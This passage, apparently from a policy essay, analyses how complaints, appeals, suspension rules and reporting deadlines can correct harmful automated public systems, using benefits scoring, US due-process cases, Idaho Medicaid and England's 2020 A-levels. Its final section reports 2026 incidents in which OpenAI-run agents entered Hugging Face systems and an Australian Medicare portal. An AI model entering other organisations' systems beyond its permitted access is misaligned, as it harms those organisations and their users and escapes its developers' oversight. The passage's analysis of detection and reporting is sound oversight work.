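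The city's contract with the supplier must name the office that can pause the system, demand a correction or end the arrangement. The benefits office then could not respond to a finding against the scoring system by saying that only the developer can change it.

Mushkani's example of the design, a public-works project in Montréal, is an illustration rather than a trial. The thesis also leaves systems used for enforcement to further, stricter rules. A system that cuts people's benefits is more like an enforcement system than like a map of pleasant streets.

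Anyone who adopted the idea would have to decide how many complaints make a cluster. Suppose the city orders a review whenever claimants win ten appeals on the same ground within three months. If claimants won 80 appeals a year, half of them about irregular income, that ground would average ten wins a quarter, just enough to trigger a review. If only 0.2 per cent of wrongly treated claimants appealed, the rate that families suing UnitedHealth allege for its policyholders, there would be about two such wins a quarter, too few to trigger one. A low threshold would suit a system whose users rarely complain, though it would cause some unnecessary reviews.

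The office could also keep the number down by settling. If it conceded five of the ten appeals before the tribunal ruled, the count would show only five wins. The rule should therefore include every complaint the office settles or concedes, and the tribunal or another outside body should keep the tally. The claimant could then accept her £600 without a hearing, and her case would still count towards the review.

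## Whether the answer comes in time

A review that begins after ten successful appeals may fix the scoring system for next year's claimants, but this year's claimant has rent to pay on the first of the month. How much a complaint protects her depends on three clocks:

- how fast the system causes harm;
- how fast anyone learns of the harm;
- how fast a body can reach a decision and have it carried out.

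### Harm before correction

A simple formula connects the three:

harm before correction = people affected per day × harm to each × days until the system stops

The first clock sets the first two terms, and the other two clocks together set the number of days. If the scoring system makes 10,000 wrong cuts a year, it makes about 27 a day, and each costs a claimant £600. Suppose nobody notices the pattern for 60 days, the tribunal takes another 120 days to rule, and the office takes 30 more to carry out the ruling. The system then runs for 210 days and costs claimants 27 × £600 × 210, or about £3.4 million. Each day costs them £16,200. Noticing the pattern within a week would save 53 days, almost as many as the 60 saved by halving the tribunal's time.

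The office could also reduce the number of people affected. If it had tried the system on one claim in twenty, the same 210 days would have cost about £170,000. But a small trial produces fewer complaints, so it needs its own checks or problems will take longer to find.

The formula treats every day as equally harmful, which is often wrong for an individual. A claimant who is £50 short may cover the first month from savings but lose her flat in the sixth.

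### Who goes without during the appeal

Under a rule of *suspensive effect*, a complaint puts the contested decision or system on hold until somebody decides the complaint. In Germany, an objection to an administrative decision normally suspends it, though statutes make many exceptions, such as for taxes. In the EU's own courts, a lawsuit suspends the contested measure only if the judges order it.

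Suppose an appeal against a £50-a-month cut takes six months.

| | The cut applies during the appeal | The cut waits for the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant is right | She goes without £300 and gets it back at the end | She loses nothing |
| The office is right | The office saves £300 | The office pays out £300 that it may not recover |

If 1,000 people appeal and 800 of them are right, an immediate cut withholds £240,000 from people who are entitled to it. Suspending the cut would instead pay £60,000 to people who are not. If only 100 are right, the figures are £30,000 and £270,000. But each pound matters more to the claimant than to the city, because the city can more easily borrow for six months.

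Suspension also gives the office a reason to send the file promptly, because the office then pays £50 a month until the tribunal rules. Without suspension, it keeps £50 for every month the claimant waits.

A complaint could suspend the whole system rather than one cut. In the earlier example, a complaint on day 60 would then limit the harm to about £970,000 instead of £3.4 million. But one person's complaint, perhaps a mistaken one, would stop the system for everybody.

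### A hearing before the cut or after it

The US Supreme Court has given two influential answers on when a hearing must take place. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City had stopped welfare payments to people it considered ineligible. It gave them seven days' notice and let them write to a senior official, but they could have a full hearing only after the payments had ended. By five votes to three, the court ruled that the Constitution's guarantee of due process required a hearing first. An eligible person who loses welfare may have nothing to live on while she waits, and it is hard to fight a bureaucracy while looking for food and shelter. The hearing could be informal, but recipients had to be able to speak, question witnesses against them and bring a lawyer. An impartial official had to decide and give reasons.

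In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court declined to extend this rule to disability insurance. The government had ended George Eldridge's payments after considering a questionnaire and medical reports. He could have a hearing afterwards, though people in his position typically waited more than a year for the result. The court weighed three factors:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it;
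3. the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguards.

The majority held that a later hearing was enough. Disability insurance did not depend on financial need, so a worker who lost it might have other income or could apply for welfare. Decisions rested mostly on written reports by medical specialists, so an oral hearing was less likely to correct errors than in a dispute over whether someone was telling the truth. Justice Brennan dissented, pointing out that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

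The second factor is hard to measure. The reversal rate put to the court ranged from 3.3 to 58.6 per cent, depending on which cases one counted. As with the American health insurers, a high reversal rate among people who appeal does not show how often the agency is wrong overall.

If an American court heard the benefits claimant's case, the first factor would mostly favour her. Housing benefit depends on need, as welfare did in *Goldberg*, although she is losing only a third of it. On the second factor, the office would argue that payslips are as reliable as medical reports and leave little for an oral hearing to settle. That is a good argument against a long hearing but a weak one for cutting her benefit before she can respond, because the caseworker never looked at the payslips. A letter that gave the reason for the cut and allowed her two weeks to send in the payslips would expose the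 error.

That safeguard would also do well on the third factor. At £20 an hour, a 25-minute check costs about £8. If one cut in ten is wrong and the claimant would otherwise wait six months for her £300, each check prevents an average of £30 from being wrongly withheld. A full appeal costs far more (£455 on an old National Audit Office estimate), but the office pays for it whether it comes before or after the cut. Holding the appeal first adds the cost of paying people who go on to lose, and of any additional appeals that the payments attract.

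American rules for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities, follow this reasoning. An agency must normally send a notice at least ten days before it reduces someone's services. If the person asks for a hearing before the reduction takes effect, the services continue until the decision, though the agency may try to recover their cost if she loses. The services can be reduced before the decision if the only dispute is about law or policy. A person who says the agency added up her income wrongly therefore has firmer protection than one who accepts the sum but objects to the rule.

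### The case against automatic suspension

Justice Hugo Black, who dissented in *Goldberg*, predicted that the ruling's protection of existing welfare claimants would hurt new applicants. If a government cannot quickly stop paying someone, he argued, it will investigate applicants for longer before it starts paying them.

Automatic suspension also gives claimants a reason to bring weak appeals. If all 100,000 claimants whose benefit the office cuts in a year appealed, and 90,000 of the cuts were right, six months of continued payments would cost the city £27 million. The tribunal would also take longer to hear everyone, which would extend the payments. The office could demand the money back, but many claimants would have spent it, and fear of the debt might deter some who were entitled to appeal.

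A single rule on whether appeals suspend decisions would be a mistake. Automatic suspension helps affected people when they contest an operator's decision, but it can hurt them when an operator contests a regulator's. If Cruise's challenge had suspended the order against it, its driverless taxis could have stayed on the road after one of them dragged a pedestrian.

*Interim relief* is one compromise. A judge decides quickly whether to suspend a decision, usually by asking how strong the case looks, whether later payment could repair the harm, and who would suffer more from waiting. Regulators sometimes have a similar power. In March 2023, ten days after a ChatGPT data leak, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It lifted the order about a month later, after the company made changes. Such relief can be narrow, so in the benefits case it might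 suspend only cuts based on irregular income.

Another compromise is a deadline with a default outcome. If the cut lapses when the office fails to answer within 30 days, a claimant whose letter goes unanswered loses at most a month of the money that was cut. Dutch law uses a weaker version, in which an authority that is still late after a reminder owes the applicant a daily penalty, up to a total of €1,442. Either rule gives the office a reason to answer on time, but doesn't deter a hasty refusal.

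Review before deployment can prevent harm. Lawfare recommends that agencies use realistic cases to test both a system and the means of challenging it before they introduce the system. The benefits office could give volunteers twenty wrong decisions and measure how many they get corrected and how long it takes.

### Fourteen years in Idaho, four days in England

The litigation over Medicaid in Idaho shows how long a remedy can take after complainants win. The state used a budget tool to set how much each adult with a developmental disability could spend on support at home. When the state cut their budgets, some of them sued. The ACLU of Idaho, which represents them, says on its *K.W. v. Armstrong* page that they filed the case on 18 January 2012 and that the state called its formula a trade secret. They obtained an injunction that stopped the cuts and made the state disclose the formula, and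 an appeals court upheld the injunction in 2015.

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025), the judge found in March 2016 that the tool was so unreliable and arbitrary that it violated due process. In January 2017 he approved a settlement in which the state promised a new tool and aimed to have it ready within 24 months. After three years without one, he set a deadline of June 2022, which the state also missed.

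One reason for the delay was that Idaho had accepted extra pandemic funding, and the federal Medicaid agency said the state would have to run the old and new assessments side by side for as long as the funding conditions applied. The state itself decided to wait until the conditions expired in March 2024. Another reason was that the publisher of the new assessment would not let the state show the manual to the people being assessed. After the judge ruled that they had to be able to see it in some cases, the publisher stopped working with Idaho, and the state began searching for a tool again.

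In March 2025 the judge held the state's health department in contempt. He called the decision close because the department had made serious efforts, but said it should have asked him for more time instead of delaying on its own authority. He ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring. After more than thirteen years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements". Officials were still choosing a new assessment tool in September 2025. It was still not in use in April 2026, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026). Lawmakers had meanwhile taken back part of a 2022 pay rise for care providers. Some of them said the rise had been meant partly for the new tool.

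England withdrew its A-level algorithm four days after students received their grades on Thursday 13 August 2020. Pi and colleagues record that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, had called the system "robust" and "dependable". On the Monday, after student protests and pressure from members of his own party, the government let students have the grades their teachers had submitted wherever those were higher. Individual appeals played almost no part in the reversal. On the Saturday, the exams regulator had published rules for appeals based on mock exams, but it withdrew them within hours.

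| | A-levels in England | Medicaid budgets in Idaho |
|---|---|---|
| How the harm arrived | To everyone on one morning | To each person at an annual review |
| How people learned of it | By comparing their grades with their teachers' predictions | Through notices that the judge found inadequate, then a lawsuit |
| What could replace the system | Teachers' grades, already on file | A new tool that the state had to choose, test and introduce |
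| Who had to cooperate | Ministers and the exams regulator | The state, the federal Medicaid agency, a publisher and the plaintiffs' lawyers |

Pi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the alternatives available and the capacity to enforce a decision. The alternatives seem more important here. No court ordered the English government to act, while Idaho faced a judge who could punish it for contempt. But English ministers could adopt the teachers' grades in an afternoon, and the judge could not produce a budget tool by ordering one. England also had to decide the grades only once, while Idaho needs a method that works every year.

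The comparison is less one-sided if stopping a system counts separately from replacing it. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* tells participants that their budgets will stay at the highest level they have received since July 2011 until the new method is ready. This interim relief has kept the original cuts from doing fourteen years of damage. It protects people less well if their needs have grown, although they can apply for a larger budget on health and safety grounds. The relief also puts some of the cost of delay on the state, which was still slow to act. This suggests that such pressure achieves little when other parties can block progress.

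Even four days was too long for some English students, because universities had started giving places to other applicants on the first morning. The admissions service estimated that about 15,000 students rejected by their first-choice university now had the grades to get in, and some had to wait a year. The quick alternative also made it harder to compare these students with those of other years, because the share of entries graded A or A* rose from about 25 per cent in 2019 to about 38 per cent.

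### Agents that finish within the hour

An AI agent can finish doing harm before anyone has written a complaint. The table sets out who knew what, and when, in two 2026 incidents in which agents run by OpenAI entered other organisations' systems. The dates for the Hugging Face incident come mostly from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and the press coverage of it. The Australian incident involved a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from emails and messages that the government released in November.

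| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| The agents acted | 11–13 July | 19 June, between about 4 and 5 a.m. |
| OpenAI knew | 20 July | By 12 August |
| The affected organisation knew | By 16 July | 11 September |
| The public knew | 16 July, and OpenAI's part in late July | 23 September |

Hugging Face had noticed its intruders, but Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, did not notice that the portal had been accessed. OpenAI discovered the access only when it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs, at least in part because nobody outside the company had alerted it.

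In the Medicare case the first clock ran for about an hour, and the second for up to 54 days at OpenAI and 84 at Services Australia. OpenAI emailed the agency at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, 29 days after it had documented the incident. The message went to an address for tip-offs from the public and sat there for almost 36 hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that staff checked the address once a day. Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September, told the country's digital intelligence agency at 5.26 p.m. and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September.

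Even a regulator that decided within a day could not have stopped the agent. Only limits that OpenAI had set in advance, or a supervisor watching at that moment, could have done so. Speed still mattered afterwards, because the weakness stayed open to others for 88 days. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and the agency had taken just as long to respond, the portal would have been offline 29 days sooner.

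The harm seems to have been limited. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said there was no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's personal Medicare information, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. But he told OpenAI's chief executive that the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have responded better.

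### Reporting deadlines

The next table compares OpenAI's 29 days with deadlines in current rules, most of which would not have applied to this incident. The last column shows when each deadline would have fallen if counted from 12 August.

| Rule | Who must report | Time allowed after learning of the incident | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity | Operators of important services | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for a fuller report | 13 August for the warning |
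| GDPR | The organisation responsible for leaked personal data | 72 hours | 15 August |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models, which is voluntary | Developers of the most advanced models | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | 15 days, and less for deaths or major disruption | 27 August |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 27 August |

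OpenAI missed all these dates but did not necessarily break a law. SB 53 covers a short list of critical incidents, most of which involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and access to a statistics portal probably does not qualify. NIS2 and the GDPR mostly place the duty to report on the organisation whose systems or data are affected. Australia's law on critical infrastructure does the same, and gives that organisation as little as 12 hours to report the most serious incidents. This makes sense when the intruder is a criminal, who will never report himself, but it works badly when the intruder is a company's own agent, because the company may know about the intrusion weeks before the victim does.

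The Australian government set up a taskforce to look for gaps in its reporting rules and check whether OpenAI had broken the law. Government sources initially thought it probably had not, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian-language summary of reporting by the broadcaster ABC.

In September, news outlets reported OpenAI's own targets for publicly disclosing incidents, which a ministerial adviser had quoted in one of the released emails. The company aimed to publish within six business days if an incident was ready for disclosure and within twelve if it needed a minor investigation. Counted from 12 August, those targets would have fallen on 20 and 28 August. But OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, and it can change the targets.

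Every deadline in the table runs from the moment an organisation learns of an incident. A developer that reviews its agents' activity once a year could report each incident the day after discovering it and still leave a victim uninformed for a year. Legislators could close this gap by also requiring regular reviews. If OpenAI had to check its agents' activity every 30 days and report within 15, Services Australia would have heard within 45 days instead of 83. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, said that reports must be timely, complete and sent to the right place. The legislation that the government plans for 2027 could meet all three criteria and still not cover the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the incident.
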